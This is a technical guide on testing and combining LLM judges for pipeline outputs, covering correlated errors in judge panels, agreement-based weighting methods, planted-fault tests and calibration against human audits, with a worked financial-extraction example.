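If two extractors have defect rates of 10% and 30%, a judge with 75% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 16.5% and 29.5% of their outputs, so the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 13. A judge as lenient as the one in Im's main experiment, with a recall of about 8% and a false-alarm rate of about 3%, flags 3.5% and 4.5%, which leaves a gap of one point. Both judges rank the extractors correctly, but the gap reaches twice its standard error at about 80 outputs per extractor with the first judge and about 3,000 with the second.

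Even a comparison between two candidates depends on the judge being equally good at catching both candidates' mistakes. If one extractor leaves a field blank when it fails and the other copies a plausible number from the wrong line, the judge will catch more of the first one's errors. The second extractor can then look better even if its defect rate is higher. Numerical scales have a similar problem when a judge gives nearly everything 10 out of 10, because the better candidate has no room to score higher.

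The other biases also cancel when they affect both candidates equally. Order effects even out if each candidate comes first equally often. A preference for length cancels if the candidates' outputs are equally long, and the bias from knowing a run's result cancels if their runs succeed equally often. But builders usually compare candidates because they differ, and a cheap model that writes less and fails more often will lose points for both reasons, even on steps it did well. A builder can rate a sample of both candidates' outputs by hand to see whether the judge makes different mistakes about each, and can also use those ratings to correct the scores.

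## Using several judges at once

A second call to the same judge tends to repeat its mistakes, but a different model might make different ones, which a majority vote could correct. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. If every voter is right more often than not, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority becomes nearly certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

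Suppose three judges check the figures from the accounts pipeline, and each gets 80% of them right. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such judges, the majority would be right 98% of the time. A unanimous verdict looks even safer, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence and a 2–1 split as medium-confidence.

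Now suppose the judges share some tendencies, so that on 40% of the figures they are either all right or all wrong. On the rest, their verdicts are independent. Each judge is still right 80% of the time.

| | Independent mistakes | Partly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 89.6% | 85.8% |
| All three agree | 52.0% | 71.2% |
| A unanimous verdict is right | 98.5% | 88.1% |

The judges agree more often than before, but a unanimous verdict is nearly eight times as likely to be wrong.

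The usual summary of this loss is the effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they err on exactly the same items. The denominator is the same correction that applies to several steps from one run. With φ at 0.4, as in the example, three judges count as 1.67 independent votes and nine count as 2.14. Adding more judges can never raise the count above 1/φ, which is 2.5 here. Calculating φ requires gold labels, because the builder has to know which verdicts were errors.

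### Nine judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this loss with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it picks the better of two explanations. Each item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

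On the main dataset, MNLI, the average error correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Kohli also simulated how judges with the same error rates on easy, medium and hard items would have performed if their mistakes had been unrelated.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best member's accuracy | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
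| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. They were all wrong on the other 29, though nine independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong.

Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. Two models from the same family had an error correlation only 0.047 higher than two from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated, reducing the effective votes to 1.94. The last four judges added little, since five judges already provided 1.96 effective votes on average.

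Some of the shared errors may come from items where the most common human answer isn't clearly correct. Kohli deliberately took a third of the items from those that divided the human annotators most, and 36 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong came from that third. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes.

The figure of about two votes comes from short texts, so it may not carry over to the steps of a pipeline. Judges of a pipeline step have another reason to make the same mistakes, because they usually read the same rubric and the same view. If the view leaves out the income statement, no judge can use it to notice that the extractor copied cash interest instead of interest expense.

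Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors can be more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels on 400 pairs of answers in which one answer was known to be better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an error correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. Their majority was still right on 93.3% of pairs. A panel of five small open models, each with two prompts, was equivalent to 3.75 independent votes, but its majority was right on only 60.3% of pairs, counting ties as wrong. The effective number of votes shows how much the builder overstates the evidence by counting every vote as independent, but it doesn't show which panel is more accurate.

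That overstatement can change a decision. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether the ten-judge panel significantly favored the better answers. The result was significant in 79% of the sets when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they counted each pair once. A builder comparing two extractors should average the judges' votes on each figure first, then calculate the standard error across figures or runs.

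### Estimating error rates from agreement

A majority vote gives an unreliable judge as much weight as a reliable one. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each judge's error rates without gold labels, using only the pattern of agreement among the judges.

Suppose judges A, B and C each pass or flag the same 20 figures. All three agree on seven. A disagrees with the other two on one figure, and B and C each do so on six. The full method estimates each judge's recall and false-alarm rate, and how common defects are. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses one accuracy per judge and assumes that half the figures are defective.

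1. Treat the majority verdict on each figure as provisionally correct.
2. Compare each judge with those verdicts. A differs on one of 20, so its estimated accuracy is 95%. B and C each differ on six, so theirs is 70%.
3. Use these accuracies to recalculate how likely each verdict is to be right. On the figure where A stands alone, the odds in A's favor are (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7), or about 3.5 to 1. The method now sides with A against the majority.
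4. Estimate the accuracies again, using the new probabilities in place of the majority verdicts. A rises to about 96%, while B and C fall to about 66%. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

In this example A's estimated accuracy approaches 100%, and A ends up deciding every verdict. This is reasonable if the judges err independently, because two inaccurate judges will then often disagree. A judge that agrees with both of them more often than they agree with each other is probably the accurate one.

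This reasoning fails when judges share errors. Suppose A and B both accept cash interest paid as interest expense, but C does not. Six of the 20 figures are cash interest. C flags all six, A and B pass them, and all three judges are right about the other 14. The method estimates that A and B are 100% accurate and C is 70% accurate, when the reverse is true. Further rounds don't change the estimates, and more figures of the same kind would only make the wrong estimates look more certain.

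Results on real panels are mixed. In Kohli's study, the method did slightly worse than majority voting on MNLI (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on AlphaNLI (89.5% against 88.7%). Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, tested the weakness by adding four exact copies of one judge to a panel of seven. On LLMBar, a test of judges that includes deliberately misleading answers, the squared error of a Dawid–Skene-style method rose from 0.206 to 0.286.

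Agreement can still help to identify weak judges. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) used a simpler model that estimates how closely each judge's scores follow the panel's consensus on quality and how strictly the judge scores. Its 14 judges scored summaries, dialogue replies and translations. The resulting weights correlated at 0.65 to 0.82 with how well each judge matched human ratings, which the method never used. A judge whose scores don't follow the others' is probably a poor one. But weighting judges this way would still favor A and B over C in the cash-interest example.

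Ahn also found that Dawid and Skene's method needs a lot of data. With a panel of five judges and 1,600 summaries, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.555, compared with 0.521 for a plain average. With 50 summaries, the correlations were 0.529 and 0.526, while Ahn's own method still reached 0.550. A builder with a few dozen examples of a subtask would therefore gain almost nothing by using Dawid and Skene's method instead of a plain average.

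### Modeling the causes of shared errors

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from the other things that make judges' scores rise and fall together, such as a preference for long answers. Their method works in three stages:

1. A program measures which judges' scores still move together after it accounts for the scores of all the other judges.
2. It splits these links into two parts, direct links between a few judges and hidden factors that affect many of them.
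3. It takes the strongest hidden factor to be quality, treats the rest as sources of bias, and weights the judges by how closely they follow the quality factor.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 public datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small models. CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. Its largest reduction in error was 26.8% relative to a majority vote over the numerical scores, but on the same dataset its error was only about 9% lower than with plain averaging.

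The other six datasets involved classification or a choice between two answers. The version of CARE that worked well on scores did worse than majority voting on three of them. A second version, which first sorts the judges into roughly independent groups, beat majority voting on all six. Dawid and Skene's method was about 55% accurate on two of the six, where majority voting reached 70%, but it beat majority voting on three others.

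CARE was especially good at rejecting some answers that had no content. When the whole answer was the phrase "Thought process:", the majority of judges accepted it as correct 67% of the time, while CARE never did. When the answer was the single word "Solution", CARE reduced wrong acceptances only from 56% to 37%.

This method assumes that quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If the scores depend more on length than on correctness, the third stage will label length as quality and give the most weight to the judges whose scores depend on it most. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the third stage's choice against a small set of human ratings when this might be happening, but a builder with no ratings can't tell whether it is.

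Discounting redundant votes is a more direct remedy, but Hossain and colleagues had little success with it. One of their rules gave less weight to agreement among judges whose errors were correlated, and another counted only support from outside a group of judges with a known weakness. The second rule helped on data they constructed so that the group failed together. On eight fact-checking datasets, neither rule beat a simple majority vote.

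### Calling fewer judges

Zhu and colleagues propose a method for choosing which judges are worth paying for. Using a set of outputs with gold labels, it adds one judge at a time and measures how much each one reduces the error, given the judges already on the panel. It stops adding judges when no remaining judge improves the result by more than a fixed threshold. The method drops judges that add nothing, calls broadly useful ones on every item, and calls specialists only on the kind of item where they help.

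This method reached 73.3% accuracy on LLMBar with an average of 3.5 calls per item, compared with 66.9% for all seven judges and 68.2% for the best single judge. A stricter threshold reached 74.4% with two calls. On two other tests, the method stopped after one judge. But on a set of mathematics problems and a set of answer comparisons, a model trained on all the judges' outputs had a lower error than the smaller panels.

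LLMBar suits this approach because its items are already sorted into natural cases and several kinds of misleading ones, so the method can use the right specialist judge for each kind. In a pipeline with fixed stages, the outputs are also already sorted, by subtask, so one judge might be worth using only for search plans and another only for extracted figures.

Li (2026) warns in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* against dropping judges merely because they are inaccurate. On four benchmarks, Li estimated how likely each verdict was to be right, and the estimates were better with the full panel than with only the five most accurate judges. A weak judge's disagreement can indicate that an item is difficult. A judge that is right only 30% of the time on yes/no questions is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because a program can reverse its verdicts. Li's warning is compatible with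 dropping duplicate judges, which add no new information. But both approaches need gold labels, because without them nobody would know which judge to reverse.

### What a panel can do without labels

Panels became popular partly because of *Replacing Judges with Juries*, in which Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of smaller models did better than a single large judge, cost less than a seventh as much, and showed less bias towards any one model family. Kohli describes that comparison as one between a panel and the average single judge. On that reading, the two studies are compatible. Kohli's panel reached 72.0% accuracy on MNLI, well above its nine judges' average of 67.5% and about equal to the best judge's accuracy.

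A builder without labels therefore has a good reason to use a panel. The panel's best member may match or beat it, but the builder can't identify that member without gold labels. A builder who picks one judge blindly could get the worst one, which was right 64.4% of the time on MNLI. A small panel protects against that risk, and Kohli's results suggest that going beyond about five judges adds little.

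A panel's disagreements can also help people choose which outputs to review. When any of Kohli's judges disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Those 681 items contained about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes. They also made up two thirds of the dataset, so reading them all would save little work compared with reading everything, and a builder with limited time should start with the closest votes. Some of the outputs with close votes will be sound. Kohli's judges tended to disagree where people did too, and repeated split votes on one criterion may mean that the rubric is unclear.

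The most encouraging evidence about agreement comes from single agent steps. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at risky points in a task and had five judges assess the next thought or action, for example by deciding whether the action was safe. Three people independently labeled each sample. The panel's most common verdict matched the human label on 76.5% of 226 samples, and on 97.7% of those where all five judges agreed. The judges had help from rubrics that Shang and colleagues refined using these same samples, and the judges of safety also read a written explanation of the risk. Unanimous verdicts may also be more common on easy cases.

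Unanimous verdicts were thus wrong about 2% of the time in one study and 9% in another, and both studies needed human labels to measure this. A builder without labels can't tell from the judges' agreement which figure is closer to their own pipeline's, so it is worth having a person read some of the unanimous passes as well as the split votes.

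## Testing a judge without human labels

A builder can learn a good deal about a judge before anyone rates an output. Google's guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, on Chrome for Developers, calls for 30 to 50 human-rated examples before the builder trusts a judge. If one output in five is defective, that set contains only six to ten defects, too few to show which kinds the judge misses. For tests that don't need ratings, a program can generate hundreds of examples. These tests can show with little effort that a judge is unfit, but they can't establish that it shares an expert's idea of quality.

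### Scoring the same item twice

The cheapest test is to run the judge twice on about 100 outputs, with the same prompt and settings, and count the verdicts that change. If many change, the judge is too noisy for a single verdict to be reliable, or the rubric is vague. If few change, the judge is consistent, but that is only weak evidence that its verdicts are correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, calls self-consistency a "conditional proxy for correctness" and advises against using it alone as a confidence score.

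Some repetition is due to chance. A judge that passed 95% of outputs at random would repeat 90.5% of its verdicts on a second run. *Rating Roulette* (2025) argues for measures that correct for this, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but can handle more than two sets of ratings.

The builder should compare the judge's reasons across runs, as well as its verdicts. *The Stability Trap* (2026) tested judges on two human-resources applications and found that more than 99% of the verdicts agreed across runs, but the reasoning behind them was much less stable. With the extractor's rubric, a program can check whether the judge quoted the same line of the filing in both runs.

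The second run is worth doing on another day. Scale AI's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance* describes identical tests whose results varied by as much as 10–15% from day to day. Mohammadi reran a judge with the same model and instructions after updating the software that serves the model, and 111 of 400 verdicts changed. The number of clean runs it flagged fell from 33 to 23 out of 100. A second judge, which used the same model but had different instructions and more information, changed only 8 verdicts. The builder should therefore keep a fixed set of outputs and rescore it after every update.

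Another check, which needs no extra calls, is how well a judge's overall verdict follows from its scores on the separate criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) measured this and found that many widely used judges don't follow their rubrics faithfully. If a judge gives a plan high marks on every criterion and a low mark overall, something outside the rubric is affecting the score. The extractor's rubric avoids this because a program computes the verdict.

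### Changing what should not matter

The next test changes something irrelevant to quality, such as the order of two answers, the length of an explanation or the formatting, and scores the output again. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, so the builder has to compare the number of changes with the number in the plain repeat. The direction of the changes matters too. If ten verdicts change when the program adds a useless explanation, and nine of them go from fail to pass, chance is an unlikely cause, because it would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

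Formatting bias is worth testing separately. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared five judge models on pairs of answers and found formatting biases from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favor of markdown, with its headings and bullet points, over plain prose. The order of the answers had an effect of at most 0.04. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones.

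Soumik also included pairs in which one answer was cut short. The judges picked the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, so they could tell an incomplete answer from a concise one. A builder who tests a judge with padded outputs should also test it with truncated ones, because a judge that ignores length would pass the padding test but might miss the cuts.

The results for one subtask may not hold for another. Fronset, a company that ranks models for pipeline steps, reports the average length of the answers its judges preferred (*Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability*, 2026). On claim refinement, the preferred answers were shorter, at 1,561 tokens (word fragments) against 1,762 for the others. On factual claim refinement, they were longer, at 2,951 against 2,064. These are ordinary answers, so differences in quality may explain the preferences, and only a padding test can rule that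 out.

A judge that passes every output would do perfectly on both of these tests, and some judges come close to doing this. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study from the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models on checking feedback. The models recognized valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The builder therefore also has to test the judge with changes that should lower the score.

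### Planting a known defect

A program can insert a fault into a correct output and check whether the judge detects it. For example, it can replace Harrow Foods' interest expense of 20 million with the 12 million the company paid in cash. Nobody has to label the result, because the program records what it changed.

*BabelJudge* applies this idea to comparisons between two runs of an agent. It starts with a good run and damages a copy in one of nine ways:

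- changing the value of an argument in a tool call
- removing a required argument
- adding a meaningless argument
- replacing a tool's name with another from the same run
- inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist
- dropping an intermediate step
- altering a tool's result
- cutting the run off halfway
- repeating steps that add nothing

The judge sees each pair in both orders and should prefer the original. The repeated steps test for a preference for longer runs.

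*BabelJudge* tests judges on written answers rather than agent runs, and damages the answers in similar ways. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters chose the original answer 81.5% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili. It preferred answers padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 judgments in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi, though these samples are small. In English, reversing the order of the answers changed the verdict on 37% of pairs but changed the original's win rate by only 7 percentage points. Reversals in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

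The test is valid only if the damage makes the output worse. Changing the digits does nothing to an answer that has no digits, so a judge is right to call the two versions a tie. Dropping a useless step from a run may even improve it.

#### Comparing each fault with its clean original

A high recall on planted faults can mislead if the judge also flags the clean versions. Suppose a judge flags 75 of 100 planted faults, but also flags 60 of the 100 correct figures they came from. Paired discrimination, Mohammadi's measure, subtracts one share from the other:

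paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

Here the score is 0.75 − 0.60, or 0.15. A score of 1 means the judge flags every faulty run and none of the originals, and 0 means it flags runs equally often with and without the planted faults.

Mohammadi tested this on a simulated support desk for refunds. A fixed script verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, either pays the correct refund or passes the case to a person, and then replies. The script always follows the procedure, so its runs are clean. The tools don't enforce the procedure and will pay a refund without an eligibility check.

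A program planted each fault by editing one step of a clean run and replaying the run, so that the tool results still fit the calls. This produced 50 runs for each of six faults, and 100 clean runs brought the total to 400. Two judges used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. One read only the customer's request and the agent's reply, while the other read the whole trace and had instructions to check every step.

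| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: paired score | Step-checking judge: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Pays without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Pays the wrong amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% |
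| Stops early with a holding message | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% |

On the first four faults, the reply-only judge read the same text for the faulty run and its clean original. It could not detect those faults, but its recall reached 76%. The judge often flagged replies about refunds, including 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, and some faults can only occur where a refund is due. Its recall was highest on faults that the program had planted in cases the judge already tended to flag.

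Overall, the reply-only judge had 61% recall and flagged 33% of the clean runs, with a paired score of +0.16. Subtracting 33% from 61% gives a higher figure, +0.28, because the faulty runs contained a larger share of refunds than the clean runs. The paired score removes that difference by comparing each faulty run with its own original. The step-checking judge had 86% recall, no false alarms in 100 clean runs and a paired score of +0.83.

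The 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged nearly every run, clean or faulty, so its yes/no verdict was useless for telling them apart, and its paired score was −0.01. It still named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so the rest of its output did contain information about the fault.

The step-checking judge did better partly because of its instructions. When Mohammadi showed the same 14-billion-parameter model every step but told it to judge the reply, its paired score on the first four faults was +0.69, compared with +1.00 when it was told to check each step. A builder who shows a judge more of the steps may therefore need to change its instructions too.

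A large test set can contain few different faults. Mohammadi's program drew its invented promises from four sentences. The step-checking judge flagged the one promising a voucher all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 appearances. Its 18% recall therefore mostly reflects how often the voucher appeared. Fifty copies of four sentences are closer to four tests than to fifty, so a builder should vary the wording of planted faults. Taking a majority vote of three runs of the judge didn't help, since all three missed the promise in 32 of the 42 cases that the majority missed.

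#### Precision when faults are rare

Three quarters of the runs in this test were faulty, far more than most builders would see in use. Mohammadi therefore calculated precision, the share of flagged runs that are really faulty, for a service with faults in 5% of its runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 would be faulty and 950 clean.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
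| Reply-only | 30.7 | 313.5 | 9% |
| Step-checking, no false alarms | 42.8 | 0 | 100% |
| Step-checking, false-alarm rate of 3.6% | 42.8 | 34.4 | 55% |

The last row is there because zero false alarms in 100 clean runs doesn't mean the true rate is zero. The 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%, and at that rate nearly half of the flags would be wrong. So 100 clean runs are too few to approve this judge for blocking releases.

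#### How far planted faults resemble real ones

Mohammadi also used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the agent in 60 runs. Rules written in code flagged 13 of them, all because the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught only 6 of those 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in a test with the same software. The runs with planted stops ended with a message that the agent was looking into the matter. In the seven runs the judge missed, the agent stopped after looking up the order but replied as if it had resolved the matter.

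Thirteen runs are a small sample, and the same model was both agent and judge. The main experiment was also narrow, with just two small models in one simple environment, so its recall figures don't apply to other judges or pipelines. Its control on the reply-only judge applies more widely, because any judge that reads only the request and reply has an expected paired score of zero on faults that leave the reply unchanged.

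Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organization, tested larger models by inserting failures into AI coding sessions, with 2,904 traces, and having the judges rate how severe each failure was. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give higher severity ratings than Claude Sonnet and Opus, so a threshold that triggers a sensible number of alerts with one judge may trigger too many or too few with another. More thinking before the verdict substantially improved the small judges but made almost no difference to the strongest ones.

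### Comparing the judge with code

Programs can check some properties of an output with certainty, and the judge should flag any output that fails such a check. For the extractor, a program can test whether the number appears on the cited page, whether the unit matches the table heading, and whether the number fits the arithmetic of the accounts. If Harrow's income statement shows an operating profit of 90 million and a profit before tax of 70 million, with only interest expense between them, the interest expense should be 20 million, and an extracted value of 12 million fails the check.

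A judge that misses errors a program can prove is unfit for those criteria. Catching them all is weaker evidence that a judge is reliable, since these are usually the easy errors. In both cases, it is sensible to keep the program in the pipeline and use the judge for the other criteria.

Mohammadi's eight rules, written in code, caught 67% of the planted faults, more than the reply-only judge, and raised no false alarms on clean runs. They caught every case of four types of fault but missed the other two types entirely, because no rule required the agent to read the policy or checked the promises in its reply.

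A rule is useful for testing a judge only if breaking it is always a mistake. Mohammadi's ninth rule required the same sequence of tools as the script. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy, with no false alarms on the scripted runs. But when a real agent ran the desk, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other rules had passed, mostly because the agent had handed a case to a person more than once, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

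#### Measures that don't ask for a grade

For conversations, a statistical measure can provide another comparison. Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, propose three measures that use language models without asking them to grade anything:

1. To find the users' goals, a model summarizes each conversation, and a program clusters the summaries into more groups than necessary. The model then decides which groups to merge.
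2. To detect unfinished work, they train a small Llama model on logged conversations with an end marker after the last reply. They then give it a conversation without the marker. If it predicts the marker, the conversation counts as complete. If it writes further turns instead, the conversation counts as incomplete, and the extra turns suggest what is missing.
3. To measure uncertainty, a program maps every reply that the model could give with more than a chosen probability. Many different possible replies suggest that the model may pick a wrong one.

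The measure of completion assumes that each conversation has one goal and that most conversations in the log reach it. If most of the conversations share a fault, the trained model will treat that fault as normal. Soroka and colleagues made most of their incomplete examples by cutting conversations short at a random turn. These examples resemble runs that stop early more than runs that finish confidently with the wrong figure, so the measure would probably not help with the 12 million. A builder could still use it to find runs that the judge passed but that look unfinished, and read those first.

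### Predicting the final result

If some runs have a known final answer, the builder can check whether runs that end in a wrong answer tend to have lower step scores. This test takes the most compute because it requires complete runs. The judge must not see the known answer.

The invented judge flagged 46 of 200 extracted figures, including 30 of the 40 defective ones. In this simplified example, each run depends on one figure. The final answer is wrong in 90% of runs with a defective figure and, because of mistakes in other steps, in 20% of runs with a sound one. About 66% of the flagged runs therefore end in a wrong answer, compared with 25% of the runs the judge passes. If the judge flagged figures at random, the rate would be about 34% in both groups.

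Finding no difference doesn't prove that the judge is bad. A units error in all of Harrow's figures cancels in the ratio, so a judge that rightly flags it will appear wrong. The test also gives little information about a step whose mistakes later steps usually repair.

Other factors, such as badly scanned reports, can also produce a difference. A bad scan may lead to both a flag and a wrong answer, even if the judge reacts to the scan and never compares the figure with the page. Running each question several times and comparing good and bad runs of the same question removes much of this problem, but only for questions on which the pipeline sometimes fails.

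### Google's three steps

According to Lagonsin, Google's October 2026 guidance recommends three ways to check a judge. The first is to have it score the same output repeatedly, since large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric. The second is to compare it with human experts. The third is to run at least two different models as judges and watch for divergence, which can reveal that a judge has deteriorated before any person reviews its work.

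Of the three parts of Lagonsin's account, only the comparison with experts requires labels. The other two, checking a judge's stability and comparing it with another judge, can miss a lenient judge without planted defects, which Lagonsin's account doesn't include. The lenient judge in Im's study would have passed the stability check easily. Comparing it with the much stricter GPT-5.6 Sol would have revealed a large disagreement, but not which judge was right. Testing both on clean and deliberately damaged runs would have shown that the lenient judge passed nearly everything, and whether GPT-5.6 Sol flagged sound work.

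### A test plan for the extractor's judge

The plan below tests the judge that grades extracted figures in the accounts pipeline, using the rubric from the section on choosing the unit and view. The sample sizes and pass marks are based on the assumptions that the judge will flag figures for a person to check and that about 5% of figures will be defective.

The builder first needs figures that are known to be correct. A program picks a clearly named row and a year from a table in a filing, copies the number, unit and page, and then writes a request that this number answers. Using 200 different filings prevents one bad scan from affecting many results.

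The program then plants 60 faults of each of five kinds, one for each of the rubric's first five criteria:

- the parent company's figure instead of the group's
- cash interest paid instead of interest expense
- the figure from the neighboring year
- two digits swapped
- thousands instead of millions

Each fault of a given kind comes from a different filing, and the program changes the page reference along with the figure when necessary. If it replaced the interest expense with cash interest but still cited the income statement, the judge could catch the fault from the page reference alone.

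| Test | What the judge scores | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Clean figures | 200 figures | At most 3 flagged as defective and 10 left unresolved |
| Planted faults | 300 figures, 60 of each kind | At least 54 of each 60 flagged as defective |
| Repeat on another day | The same 500 figures | At most 15 verdicts change |
| Harmless changes | 100 of these figures with each of 3 changes | At most 7 verdicts change for each |
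| Code checks | 400 logged figures from 100 real runs | Every figure that code proves wrong flagged |
| Final result | The verdicts on those 100 runs | Wrong answers more common in flagged runs, by at least two standard errors |

**Clean figures.** If 5% of figures are defective and the judge catches 90% of them, it would catch 45 defective figures in every 1,000. For at least half of its flags to be correct, it can raise at most 45 false alarms on the 950 clean figures, a rate of 4.7%. If it flags 3 of the 200 clean figures in the test, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 4.3%, just below that limit. A judge with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would pass this test about 86% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% about 1% of the time. The limit on unresolved figures prevents the judge from passing by declining to answer.

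**Planted faults.** A judge that catches 95% of a given kind of fault would reach the pass mark of 54 out of 60 about 97% of the time, while one that catches 80% would reach it only about 3% of the time. With five kinds, a judge that catches 95% of each would still miss at least one pass mark about 14% of the time. After a near miss, the builder should test that kind again on fresh filings without changing the pass mark. The paired score for each kind should be close to the recall. If it is much lower, the judge is flagging those filings for another reason.

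If 3% of the verdicts change when the judge is run again on the same inputs, the average error rate of the two runs is at least 1.5%, which already equals the share of false alarms allowed on clean figures.

**Harmless changes.** The program writes 20 million as 20,000,000, adds a polite explanation that contains no new information, or reverses the order of the documents the judge sees. It makes each change to 50 clean and 50 faulty figures, because a change might only make the judge miss faults. If 3% of verdicts change on a plain repeat, more than 7 in 100 would change by chance only about 1% of the time. The builder should also investigate a smaller number of changed verdicts if nearly all of them changed in the same direction.

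**Real runs.** The builder can use questions about companies that publish their own interest cover, calculated the same way, so the correct final answers are known. A run counts as flagged if the judge flags any of its figures. If the results resembled the earlier example, with 23 of 100 runs flagged, the gap of 41 percentage points would have a standard error of about 11 and would pass easily. With 25 runs, the standard error would double, and a useful judge could fail by chance.

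The whole plan requires about 1,700 judge calls. Mohammadi's step-checking judge needed about 10 seconds per run on one workstation. At that speed, the plan would take roughly five hours.

The planted faults match the rubric's criteria almost too closely. Adding 20 faults of a kind the rubric doesn't name, such as a figure that the company later restated, would show whether the judge records them under "other fault". These need no pass mark because they are meant to find gaps in the rubric.

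If the judge misses one kind of fault, the builder should first check whether the judge was given the page it needs, and only then rewrite the criterion. Unit and digit errors are better checked with code. The builder should test any change on new filings, because a prompt adjusted to one set of faults may do well on that set and no better elsewhere. An accountant still has to rate a sample of the extractor's real output, because the extractor will make mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

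## Calibrating scores against a small set of human ratings

Suppose the extractor's judge has passed its tests, and an accountant has time to check a few hundred of the figures the judge graded. The accountant's ratings show how often the judge is right about real outputs. They can also be used for calibration, which means correcting the judge's scores, or estimates based on them, for the thousands of figures that nobody checks.

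### Drawing the audit sample

In the simplest audit, the builder picks figures at random and uses the share of defects in the sample to estimate the share in the whole batch. But if 5% of the figures are defective, a random sample of 300 contains only about 15 defects, which is too few to measure recall.

The builder can find more errors by drawing extra figures from those that the judge flagged, those it marked "cannot tell" or those that failed a check in code. This targeted sample no longer resembles the batch, so the builder has to weight the results.

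Suppose the judge flags 240 of 2,000 figures. The accountant checks random samples of 100 flagged figures and 200 unflagged ones.

| | In the batch | Checked | Found defective | Estimated defects in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it | 240 | 100 | 88 | 211 |
| Judge passed it | 1,760 | 200 | 36 | 317 |
| Total | 2,000 | 300 | 124 | 528 |

The judge's recall is 40% when the sample is weighted to match the batch. Each passed figure in the sample represents 8.8 figures in the batch, and each flagged figure represents 2.4. The accountant found 124 defects in the sample, and the judge had flagged 88 of them. Weighted, that is about 211 of 528 defects. Without the weights, recall would come out at 71%. The judge's false-alarm rate is 2%, and 26% of the figures are defective, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points.

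Nearly all of that error comes from the passed figures, so they should get most of the accountant's time. An audit of only the flagged figures couldn't measure recall. The builder may also want a person to read some outputs chosen only because they look odd, which is a good way to find new kinds of fault. Those outputs should be left out of the estimates, because nobody knows how likely they were to be in the sample.

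### Rating it

Two people should rate the outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts, each other's verdicts or the name of the model. The builder should mix flagged and passed outputs together, since a batch of only flagged outputs would reveal the judge's verdict. The raters should have more information than the judge, or they may miss the same errors.

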